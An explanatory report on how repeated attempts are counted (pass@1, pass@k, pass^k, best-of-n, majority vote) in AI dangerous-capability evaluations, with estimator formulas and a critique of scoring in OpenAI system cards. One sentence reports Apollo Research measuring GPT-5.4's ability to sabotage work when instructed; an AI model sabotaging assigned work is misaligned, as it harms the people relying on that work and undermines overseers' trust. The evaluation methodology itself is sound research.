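# Pass@k, best-of-n and single-attempt scores in reports on dangerous AI capabilities

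## Attempts, successes and the four ways of counting them

Pass@k, best-of-n and single-attempt scores are ways of turning an AI model's repeated attempts at the same task into one number. AI developers need such a number when they test whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could automate AI research. The testers let the model try each task several times, then apply a rule to the results. One common rule is to give the model credit for a task if any attempt succeeds, and another is to average its scores across attempts.

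The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score. In 2026 the security company Irregular gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra ten long hacking challenges. The model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

In this report, an attempt is one independent try by a model at one task, from a fresh start to a final result. Testers also call this a "run", "trial", "rollout" or "sample". A convention is the rule that turns several attempts at each task into one reported score.

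### What depends on the score

A system card is a report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. The part on dangerous capabilities mostly compares test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give "novice" actors (people with only a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

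Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. OpenAI therefore uses automated tests as proxies and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the dangerous level. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. A high score does not settle the matter by itself, but if the automated tests stay below their thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Counting attempts in a way that produces low scores can therefore end the inquiry early.

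In the Astra card, the scoring rule alone moved one result above its threshold. The model scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on biological knowledge, against an indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, which raised the score to 90%. This rule concerns refusals, but the way repeated attempts are counted can move a result across a threshold in the same way. OpenAI treated the model as High. That decision did not depend on this result, since the model exceeded the thresholds on two of the other three tests for the High level without any adjustment.

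Capability assessments can affect how a model is developed and released. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity, based on automated tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections, and that only a small group of testers would initially get the advanced cybersecurity functions.

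Anthropic has had a policy comparable to OpenAI's since 2023. Under its "if-then" commitments, stricter safeguards follow if a model passes a certain capability level. California, New York and the European Union have started to require developers to publish such frameworks. But Anthropic (2026) conceded, when it announced the third version of its policy, that capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it did not think that those tests alone made a strong case that the risk was high. This difficulty comes from the tests themselves, so no way of counting attempts would remove it.

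### Why attempts at the same task end differently

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks the next token, usually with the help of pseudo-random numbers. That token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the decoder always picks the most probable token, while higher settings give less probable tokens a better chance (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Pass@k*).

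In a chat, one different token may change only the wording of the reply. The effect is larger in an agent, a system in which the model issues commands to tools such as a search engine or a command line, receives the output, and continues from there. One different token can change a command, which then returns different information, and everything the model does afterwards depends on that information.

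Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how early attempts at the same task diverge. They gave three models 500 software-repair tasks and collected 60,000 attempts. Pairs of attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one model at its usual temperature, the median point of divergence was the fifth token.

In one of their cases, two attempts by the same model to change a component of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a remark about searching for the component, and the other with a remark about checking the source code. The first attempt searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

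Both of these attempts took place at temperature 0, which in theory leaves nothing to chance. In practice, rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can shift the probabilities slightly. Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature 0 delayed the divergence but did not make the scores steadier. Results can also vary because a web page changes, a tool times out or the computing resources differ. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced set-ups on the same tasks. Testers can reduce some of this variation, but they cannot count on removing it. They can make several attempts, but then they have to decide how to count them.

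### The four conventions

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a hacking exercise that a model solves by recovering a hidden string of text. Suppose that on one such task the model's per-task success rate, p, is one half, meaning that on average it recovers the string in half of its attempts. The testers are interested in five attempts.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, here 50%. It is useful for readers who want to know what a typical attempt achieves. The name misleads some readers because a pass@1 score often comes from many attempts. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) treats it as equivalent to average accuracy over repeated trials. Extra attempts make the estimate more precise without changing the quantity being estimated. When Bjarnason and colleagues used only one attempt per task, the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which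 attempt they used.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The chance that all five attempts at the hacking task fail is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32, so pass@5 is 31 in 32, about 97%. A persistent user can achieve this success rate if they can make five attempts and recognise the one that worked.

Many reports give a looser any-success count, which is the number of tasks that the model solved in at least one attempt. Irregular's nine out of ten is an example. An any-success count resembles pass@k, but k is however many attempts the testers happened to make, and further attempts can only raise the count.

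Pass^k (with a caret in place of the @ sign) is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For the hacking task, pass^5 is 1 in 32, or 3%. This measure suits a person who has to rely on the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends it for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same behaviour every time. In its example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

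Best-of-n is the highest score among n attempts, and it is used for tasks that testers grade by degree. Suppose the testers scored the hacking task out of 100 by how far the model got, and the five attempts earned 20, 35, 80, 35 and 20. Best-of-5 is 80, while the average is 38. Best-of-n is useful when someone could keep the model's best result and discard the rest. If attempts can only pass or fail, best-of-n is a pass when any attempt passes, as in pass@k.

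A real test has many tasks, and the reported score is an average over them. Averaging affects the score considerably because success rates differ so much from task to task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gave one model's success rates on three programming problems as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The other figures below are calculated from those rates in the same way as for the hacking task.

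| Task | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking task (p = 0.5) | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Easy programming problem (p = 0.9) | 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |
| Middling programming problem (p = 0.17) | 17% | 61% | under 0.1% |
| Hard programming problem (p = 0.005) | 0.5% | 2.5% | under 0.1% |
| Average of the three programming problems | 36% | 54% | 20% |

Four extra attempts raise the success rate a lot on the middling problem. The easy one has little room to improve, and the hard one would need far more than five attempts, so the average rises much less than you would expect from the hacking task alone. Measured results look similar. For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%.

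Majority vote, also called consensus, is easy to confuse with pass@k because both turn several attempts into a single result. The tester collects the model's answers to a question and marks only the most frequent one. One correct answer among five is enough for pass@5, but in a majority vote it loses to four identical wrong ones. If a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right 40% of the time, pass@5 is 92%, but the majority of five attempts is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting helps when the right answer is already the one the model gives most often. An ordinary user could also take a majority vote, since choosing the answer requires no answer key, whereas pass@k assumes that someone or something can pick out the correct attempt.

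### From programming tests to hazard tests

Pass@k naturally started in programming, because a program can pick out the correct attempt. Sumith Kulal and colleagues used the measure in 2019 for software that translates pseudocode into code. It became standard in 2021 with the paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced OpenAI's Codex, a model trained to write programs. They wrote 164 small programming problems, each with unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code does what it should. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and produced at least one working solution to 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Testers still use the paper's formula for estimating pass@k with less noise.

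Chen and colleagues described pass@k as the result of letting an "oracle" that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples. An improved version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when the unit tests selected from 100 attempts. It solved 44.5% when the selection was based on the model's own confidence, measured by average token probability. Most of the gain from the other 99 attempts therefore depended on having a reliable check. Chen and colleagues justified sampling so many times by pointing out that human programmers also go through several versions and bug fixes before their code works.

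Pass@k spread quickly, and *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) lists it as a "principal evaluation metric". Hariri and colleagues argue that it ranks models unreliably when attempts are few, and would replace it with an estimate of the underlying success rate and a margin of uncertainty. Testers of dangerous capabilities more often compare one model with a fixed threshold than rank models against each other, but a noisy score makes that comparison less reliable too.

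Pass@k is workable for capture-the-flag tasks, as it was for code, because success can be verified, in this case by the recovered string. Hazard testers also had their own reason to count several attempts, since an attacker can try again. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for tests that approximate the full capability an adversary could extract from the model. This effort is generally called elicitation, and it covers prompts, tools, time and additional training as well as repeated attempts. In the October 2024 entry of its public policy history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked "basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N". It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low, and began tracking such gaps.

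## Calculating a score from a batch of runs

To calculate pass@k or pass^k, testers have the model attempt each task n times and count the successes (c). They use c and n to estimate the score for each task, then average the estimates over all tasks and attach an error range. Testers can make the estimate much steadier by using an n larger than k.

Testers have to choose the model's settings before the runs start, and the best settings depend on which score they want. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8. A high temperature makes the attempts more varied, so a large batch is more likely to contain a correct one, even if each attempt is a little worse. A batch run at a single temperature may therefore understate one of the two scores. The effect of temperature differs between models. Bjarnason and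 colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while another, Devstral-2, solved about 64% at both temperatures they tried.

### Estimating the score for one task

Making 12 attempts at each task and checking whether any succeeded gives an estimate of pass@12 that is right on average but depends heavily on luck, because each task can only score 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead made more than k attempts at each task and calculated the probability that a random group of k of them would include a success.

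Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hacking task and succeeds once. There are 1,820 ways to pick 12 of the 16 attempts. In 455 of them, all 12 attempts are failures. A random group of 12 therefore contains the success three times out of four, and the estimate of pass@12 is 0.75. If C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the general formula is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

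If fewer than k attempts failed, every possible group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, so if the testers repeated the whole batch many times, the estimates would average out to the true pass@k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a short proof. If the task's true success rate is p, any group of k independent attempts has a (1−p)^k chance of containing no success. The formula averages over all such groups in the batch, and the overlap between groups does not bias the average.

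Estimating p as c/n, the fraction of attempts that succeeded, and putting it into 1−(1−p)^k gives a score that is too low on average. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so that the true pass@2 is 0.75, and the testers make two attempts. They will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. This method gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, for a weighted average of 0.625. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted average of 0.75. The first method is too low because it is equivalent to drawing attempts from the batch with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice.

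With 16 attempts and k = 12, the two methods differ most when successes are rare:

| Successes in 16 attempts | Unbiased estimate of pass@12 | Shortcut using c/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.9995 | 0.97 |
| 5 or more | 1 | 0.99 or more |

If the true success rate is 10%, the true pass@12 is 0.72, but the shortcut gives 0.59 on average. Chen and colleagues found that a gap remained even when n was more than five times k. Because the gap shrinks as n grows, a model can also appear to improve only because the testers made more attempts.

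In the table, a single success in 16 attempts raises a task's score from 0 to 0.75, which adds more than 6 percentage points to the overall score on a 12-task test. Every success after the second adds very little.

The estimator for pass^k follows from the same argument. A random group of k attempts consists entirely of successes in C(c, k) of the C(n, k) possible cases, so:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

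With 16 attempts and k = 12, the estimate is 1 if all 16 succeed, 0.25 if 15 do, 0.05 if 14 do, and 0 if 11 or fewer do. The c/n shortcut is inaccurate here too, but in the opposite direction. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) point out in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that averaging (c/n)^k over tasks overstates pass^k. Using the shortcut for both scores would make the model look less capable with retries and more reliable without them.

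The numbers of combinations become enormous for large batches and can cause rounding errors. Testers usually avoid this by multiplying fractions, as in the program in *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware design. The program returns 1 if n−c is less than k. Otherwise it multiplies the terms 1−k/i for every whole number i from n−c+1 to n, and subtracts the product from 1. For two successes in 16 attempts and k = 12, the terms are 1−12/15 and 1−12/16, or 0.2 and 0.25. Their product is 0.05, which gives the 0.95 in the table.

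### How many attempts to make

An any-success count estimates pass@n, where n is the number of attempts at each task, so it rises as testers make more attempts. If they make more attempts at some tasks than at others, the count does not correspond to any single k. Pass@12, by contrast, refers to 12 attempts whatever the size of the batch, and a larger batch only makes the estimate more precise.

The next table shows both effects for tasks with a true success rate of 10%. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. The values here come from the exact single-task formula in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a paper on testing agents in business software.

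| Attempts per task (n) | Expected any-success score | True pass@12 | Standard error of pass@12, one task | Standard error, average of 30 such tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72% | 72% | 45 points | 8 points |
| 16 | 81% | 72% | 36 points | 7 points |
| 24 | 92% | 72% | 27 points | 5 points |
| 48 | 99% | 72% | 18 points | 3 points |

The estimate is noisiest when k equals n, because there is then only one possible group of k attempts. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, sets n to at least 2k, and Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, conclude that 2k to 4k attempts are enough for a stable estimate. For pass@12, that means 24 to 48 attempts per task. Sixteen attempts are better than 12 but still well short of that range. These figures come from tests with short answers, where another attempt takes little computing. Hariri and colleagues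 note that in practice k is often close to n because computing is expensive.

*MaP* (2025), a paper on tracking models during training, argues that pass@k reduces noise because an estimate from many samples varies far less than the result of a single attempt. This holds when the number of attempts, n, is much larger than k, but it can fail when the two are close. On a task with a 10% success rate, a single attempt estimates pass@1 with a standard error of 30 points, while 16 attempts estimate pass@12 with a standard error of 36 points. The same 16 attempts would estimate pass@1 with a standard error of 7.5 points. The noise in pass@12 comes mostly from tasks that the model rarely solves, because on a task that it solves half the time, the estimate is almost always close to 1.

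When k is larger than n, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists, because the average of any score calculated from n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while pass@k contains (1−p)^k, which has degree k. Testers then need an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. Tironi and colleagues fit a mixture of Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves, to the success counts for all tasks together and calculate the scores from the fitted curve. From five attempts per task, they tried to predict pass^60 and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. On a collection of competition mathematics problems, their method had an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 12.9 for the c/n shortcut. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for the shortcut. But when the testers had made at least k attempts,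 the unbiased estimators were more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend using them then.

The choice of curve also affects the estimate. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier method, which sorted the observed success rates into bins before fitting a Beta curve, consistently underestimated success rates. In a hazard test, that error would make a model look less dangerous than it is.

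### Averaging over tasks and attaching an error range

The testers should apply the estimator to each task separately and then average the results, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does. Pooling all the attempts first is a serious mistake. Suppose a model solves one task in all of its 16 attempts and another in none. The model's pass@12 is 50%, since retries don't help with the second task. If the testers treated the 32 attempts as one task with 16 successes, the formula would give more than 99.99%.

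The average is uncertain for two reasons. First, attempts at the same task get different scores. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one attempt and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Running more attempts reduces this noise.

The score is also noisy because the tasks are a small sample of those the testers could have chosen. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have just 12 to 40 tasks. If the testers had written a different set of 30 hacking challenges, the model would have scored differently, even with unlimited attempts at each one, so only adding tasks reduces this noise.

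For pass@1, the two parts add up in a simple way. With M tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is:

(variance of p between tasks + average of p(1−p)/n) / M

Suppose a test has 30 tasks, the model's average success rate is 50%, and the rates differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points. With one attempt per task, the standard error is 9.1 points. Ten attempts per task reduce it to 6.7 points, but an unlimited number would only reduce it to 6.4. After ten attempts per task, any remaining money is therefore better spent on new tasks, at least if the aim is to estimate hacking ability in general. With ten attempts per task, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±21 points for 12 tasks and ±11 points for 40.

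Published error ranges differ in which of these sources they include, so a reader who sees "±8 points" in a report needs to know which ones it covers. Fang and colleagues calculated the worst-case noise from attempts alone. Their 95% margin for pass@32 was ±7.9 points on a 30-task mathematics test with 128 attempts per task, and ±1.4 points on a test with 974 tasks. Tironi and colleagues included the noise from having few tasks. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, their 95% ranges spanned 25 to 30 points from end to end.

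The appropriate range depends on the claim. If a developer wants to know whether the model's true average on a particular set of tasks exceeds the threshold set for them, the range only needs to reflect the variation between attempts. But the question behind the threshold is usually broader, such as whether the model could help with attacks that are not in the test. The range for that claim also has to include the variation between tasks, and it is valid only if the tasks resemble a random sample of real attacks, which is doubtful.

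Testers commonly calculate the broader range in one of two ways. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* takes the standard deviation of the per-task estimates. Dividing this by the square root of the number of tasks gives a standard error, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin. This captures both kinds of noise, because the per-task estimates differ partly through chance in the attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the bootstrap: it draws many random sets of tasks from the original set, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the score varies between them. Each time it draws a task, it includes all 20 attempts at that task. Testers also bootstrap the attempts themselves to estimate best-of-n for graded research tasks.

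Both methods are unreliable with very few tasks. If a model solves all 12 tasks on every attempt, both give a range of zero width, as though the score were certain. The same happens if the model never succeeds, which matters for worst-case claims. Hariri and colleagues cite research showing that ranges based on the usual normal approximation are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

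### The Bayesian alternative

Hariri and colleagues propose reporting an estimate of the underlying success rate instead of pass@k. For each task, their method starts by treating every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After c successes in n attempts, the best estimate of p is (c+1)/(n+2). One success in 16 attempts gives 2/18, or 11%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. No successes in 16 attempts gives 1/18, or 6%, so the estimate is never exactly zero. The testers then average the estimates over tasks. They can also give partial credit to graded answers, or start from an earlier model's results instead of treating all success rates as equally likely.

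In its basic form, the method always ranks models in the same order as their plain average scores. Hariri and colleagues prove this, and the reason is that the estimate increases linearly with the average. The method is therefore another way to report pass@1, with an error range that remains sensible for small batches. But the range covers only the noise between attempts. It is calculated as if the tasks were fixed, so for a 12-task test it will be far too narrow to support a general claim.

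Hariri and colleagues measured how many attempts each method needs before its ranking of models settles. They gave 11 models four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem, and treated the ranking by average score over all 80 attempts as correct. They then resampled the attempts 100,000 times and recorded when each method reached that ranking and stayed there. On one set, their method needed 44 attempts on average, against about 70 for the best version of pass@k. On another, it needed 27, against about 49. On a third, the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, their method did not settle within 80 attempts.

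They also simulated two models whose true average success rates were 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 attempts at each of 30 questions, the method ranked them correctly 84% of the time. It took about 200 attempts per question to reach 95%.

A defender of pass@k can object that the "correct" ranking is the ranking by average score, which gives a built-in advantage to any method equivalent to the average score. Pass@k measures something else and may rightly rank the models differently. For example, one model might have a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while a second always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the others. The second has the higher pass@1, 40% against 30%, but the first has the higher pass@8, 94% against 40%. If the concern is an attacker who can try eight times, the first model is more dangerous, and a ranking that agreed with pass@1 would be wrong.

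The defence is convincing for rankings, but pass@k is still just as noisy when k is close to n. Hariri and colleagues also complained that pass@k has no closed formula for its variance. That objection is weak, because *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives one for a single task, and the software Hariri and colleagues released can calculate ranges for pass@k. Testers with enough attempts can report both scores from the same batch.

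### Errors in running and counting

The formulas assume that the testers fixed n in advance, recorded every attempt and kept the attempts independent. Breaking any of these conditions can distort a score in a way that readers can't detect from the score alone.

Stopping after the first success saves money but biases the estimate of pass@1. If a model succeeds half the time and the testers always stop at the first success, the average of c/n is 69%. The estimators for pass@k and pass^k fail too, because they are valid only if n did not depend on the results. Stopping early does not affect an any-success count with a fixed maximum number of attempts, since further attempts could not change the result. Testers who stop early on some tasks therefore have to report an any-success count for them and state the maximum.

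Crashed runs are harder to handle. If a server fails for reasons unrelated to the model, the testers can discard the attempt and run it again. But an agent may also crash its own environment, or run out of time because it chose a hopeless approach, and these count as failures. Suppose that 16 attempts produce two successes, eight ordinary failures and six crashes. Pass@8 is 77% if the crashes count as failures and 98% if the testers drop them. Dropping them also leaves only ten attempts, too few to estimate pass@12. It is safest to decide before the test which crashes count as failures, and to publish the number of discarded attempts.

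Automatic retries can cause the opposite problem. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists retry policies among the sources of variation in agent tests. Resending a request that failed for technical reasons is harmless. But if the test software restarts the whole task when the agent gives up, one recorded "attempt" contains several real ones, and pass@1 is too high.

Attempts are not independent if they share memory. An agent may leave files, passwords or a half-completed attack behind, so the next attempt starts from a better position. Leftovers can also make the next attempt harder, for example if the first attempt locks an account that the second one needs. Jiang and colleagues stress that testers must reset such side effects between runs. A real attacker would learn from failed attempts, so a test with shared memory may be worth doing. But its result is the success rate of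 one long attempt with many stages, and the formula for pass@k does not apply.

Jiang and colleagues also describe a counting error in which software treats the unit tests within one submission as separate attempts. A program that passes four of its ten unit tests counts as one failed attempt, but entering n = 10 and c = 4 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 98%. In their experiment with simulated agents, this error produced scores of 96% to 98% where the correct figures were 0% to 12%. The simulation shows how large the error can be, but not how often real testers make it. Testers could easily make the same mistake in hazard tests with several stages, because a model that completes four of the ten steps in a cyberattack has still made only one attempt.

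## How OpenAI counts attempts

OpenAI has counted attempts differently on different hacking tests, sometimes within a single system card. From 2024 to early 2026, it gave a model credit for a capture-the-flag task if the model succeeded at least once in 10 or 12 attempts. On other tests, it averaged the results of three attempts or gave credit for at least one success in 16 attempts. It seldom explained these choices. In September 2026 it retired the capture-the-flag test, and it plots the results of some newer tests against the amount of text the model writes.

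### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI sorted its capture-the-flag tasks into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, based on the skills they required. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, had 10 attempts at each task. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. Later that year OpenAI tested o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and allowed it 12 attempts at each task. It solved 46% of the high-school tasks, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones.

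A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so o1's 12 attempts per task gave it a slight advantage over GPT-4o's 10. If the chance that 10 attempts at a task all fail is f, the chance that 12 all fail is f^1.2. With 12 attempts, GPT-4o's score would therefore have risen from 19% to at most 22% on the high-school tasks, and from 1% to 1.2% on the professional tasks. The rest of o1's lead came from a better model, better elicitation or luck.

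A larger difference in the number of attempts would matter much more. OpenAI has publicised a rise in its models' capture-the-flag scores from 27% to 76%. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 27% of single attempts would solve 79% of the tasks within five attempts. Readers need to know that both models had the same number of attempts before they can treat such a rise as progress.

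### Three conventions in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has three hacking tests, each with its own scoring rule. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits (ways to take advantage of a security flaw), automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It assigned one test to each skill.

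| Test | Skill | Attempts per task | Rule | Score | Stated reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting flaws | 16 | pass@12 | 88% | None |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 3 | pass@1 | 86% | To measure consistency |
| Cyber range | End-to-end attacks | 16 | Any success | 73% | None |

OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating in cybersecurity. GPT-5.4 met the company's warning level on all three, so OpenAI could not rule out High capability and treated the model as High, although it was not certain that the model had the capability.

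CVE-Bench is a public collection of real security flaws in web applications. The model gets a general description of its goal but no information about the flaw and no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had technical trouble with the others. The score of 86.27% corresponds to 88 successes in 102 attempts.

OpenAI's experts considered these flaws relatively straightforward, and the company wanted to know whether the model could find them consistently. It said consistency matters because it affects how much it costs to find a flaw and may help an attacker evade systems that look for large numbers of attempted attacks. Pass@12 would have hidden both effects, since it gives full credit to a model that fails 11 times before it succeeds. Pass@1 counts the failures, but because it is an average, it doesn't show whether they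 are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few.

The missing tasks make the score hard to compare with results on the full benchmark. Depending on how the model would have done on the other six, its score on all 40 could have been from 73% to 88%. The small number of attempts also makes close scores hard to tell apart. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 83.33%, or 85 successes in 102 attempts. Even if the 34 tasks are treated as fixed, the standard error of the difference between the two models could be as large as 5 points, so a gap of three successes is weak evidence that one is better. OpenAI rated the mini below High but did not explain which result separated the two models, and its results table for the mini has no cyber range score.

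**The cyber range** is a set of 15 scenarios in simulated networks. In one, the model must exploit a web application, steal valid credentials and change access policies to move further into the network. The model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.4 passed 11 scenarios (73%), while GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model specialised in programming, passed 12 (80%).

OpenAI called this result a step down, but the whole difference comes from one scenario, in which the model had to get past a firewall. Counting any success as a pass gives unstable results when successes are rare. If a model's true success rate on a scenario is 5%, it has a 56% chance of passing with 16 attempts. Two models with this success rate would get different results about half the time. The results for the Leaked Token scenario also look erratic, since GPT-5.2-Codex passed it and the two newer models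 failed it.

The pass rates also depend on how OpenAI handled missing results. It gave GPT-5.2 Thinking a combined rate of 47%, or seven passes out of 15 scenarios, although its table shows no result for that model on four of them. The rate would be 64% if it covered only the 11 scenarios with results. GPT-5.4 leads the older model by 26 points in the published figures, but by 9 if the older model's score leaves out the missing scenarios.

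OpenAI gave no reason for using pass@12 on capture-the-flag tasks or the any-success rule on the cyber range. The most likely reason is that an adversary can try again, but that argument is weaker for the range. One range scenario requires the model to learn and evade a network's detection rules, and temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many defences at once. Under the any-success rule, a model that was caught 15 times and got through once would still pass. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the two Codex models passed this scenario, so this flaw did not affect the published scores.

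Other tests in the card count attempts differently. OpenAI used a consensus of 32 answers on one biology test and pass@1 on the other three. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how well GPT-5.4 could sabotage work when instructed to. In its summary of the results, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 had an average score of 0.56 and a best-of-10 score of 0.74, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. OpenAI does not specify there whether 0.88 is an average or a best-of-10 score, so the gap between the models could be 0.32 or 0.14.

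### "The best set of rollouts"

For each capture-the-flag task, OpenAI made 16 attempts and recorded "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". This could mean that OpenAI picked the best group of 12 attempts, or that it used the standard estimator, which averages over all groups of 12, and described it loosely.

If the phrase is literally accurate, OpenAI picked the 12 most successful of the 16 attempts. Those 12 would include a success whenever any of the 16 succeeded, so the score labelled pass@12 would really be pass@16. A task with one success in 16 attempts would score 1 instead of the standard pass@12 estimate of 0.75.

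The effect on the overall score would depend on how many tasks the model rarely solves:

| True success rate | pass@12 | Any success in 16 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 15% | 3 points |
| 7% | 58% | 69% | 11 points |
| 20% | 93% | 97% | 4 points |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1 points |

The difference is largest for tasks the model solves in about 7% of attempts. If GPT-5.4's 88% was the share of tasks it solved at least once, its pass@12 would be at least about 80%, ignoring luck in the attempts. It would be that low only if all the tasks were equally hard. A strong model solves many tasks almost every time, so its pass@12 would probably be closer to 88%.

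A "set" could also mean a batch of attempts with one configuration. OpenAI tried various prompts and supporting software, and it may have reported whichever configuration did best. This would be reasonable for a worst-case estimate, because a capable attacker would also look for the best configuration. But the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. If five configurations were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this bias by rerunning the chosen configuration and publishing the new score.

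Publishing the number of successes on each task would settle the question. Readers could then calculate pass@1, pass@12 or the any-success count for themselves.

### Averages and solved counts from outside testers

OpenAI's system cards also include results from Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. These often include both an average success rate and the number of tasks solved. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), for example, o3 solved 23 of 36 challenges, but its average success rates in the three challenge categories were 51%, 29% and 29%.

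The two measures can give quite different impressions of progress. CyScenarioBench is Irregular's test of long attacks that require planning and recovery from mistakes. OpenAI published these results for it in 2026:

| Model | Card published | Average success rate | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March | 11% | 5 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 28% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 59% | 9 of 10 |

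From March to September, the share of challenges solved doubled from 45% to 90%, while the average success rate rose more than fivefold. Judged by the share solved, GPT-5.4 looked much closer to Astra than it was on a typical attempt. The share solved also has little room to show further improvement, because a tenth solved challenge would bring it to 100%.

In the March figures, GPT-5.4 solved 45% of the CyScenarioBench challenges at least once but succeeded in only 11% of its attempts. OpenAI published no average for its own cyber range, but GPT-5.4's average there may likewise have been far below 73%. The scenarios were different, so the size of that gap can't be estimated from the CyScenarioBench results.

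Sometimes the measures rank models differently. In Irregular's set of 22 shorter challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them at least once, and Astra solved 20. But Astra's average success rate was higher in two of the three categories: 100% against 91% in finding and exploiting flaws, and 100% against 98% in simulated network attacks. It was lower only in evading detection, at 52% against 56%.

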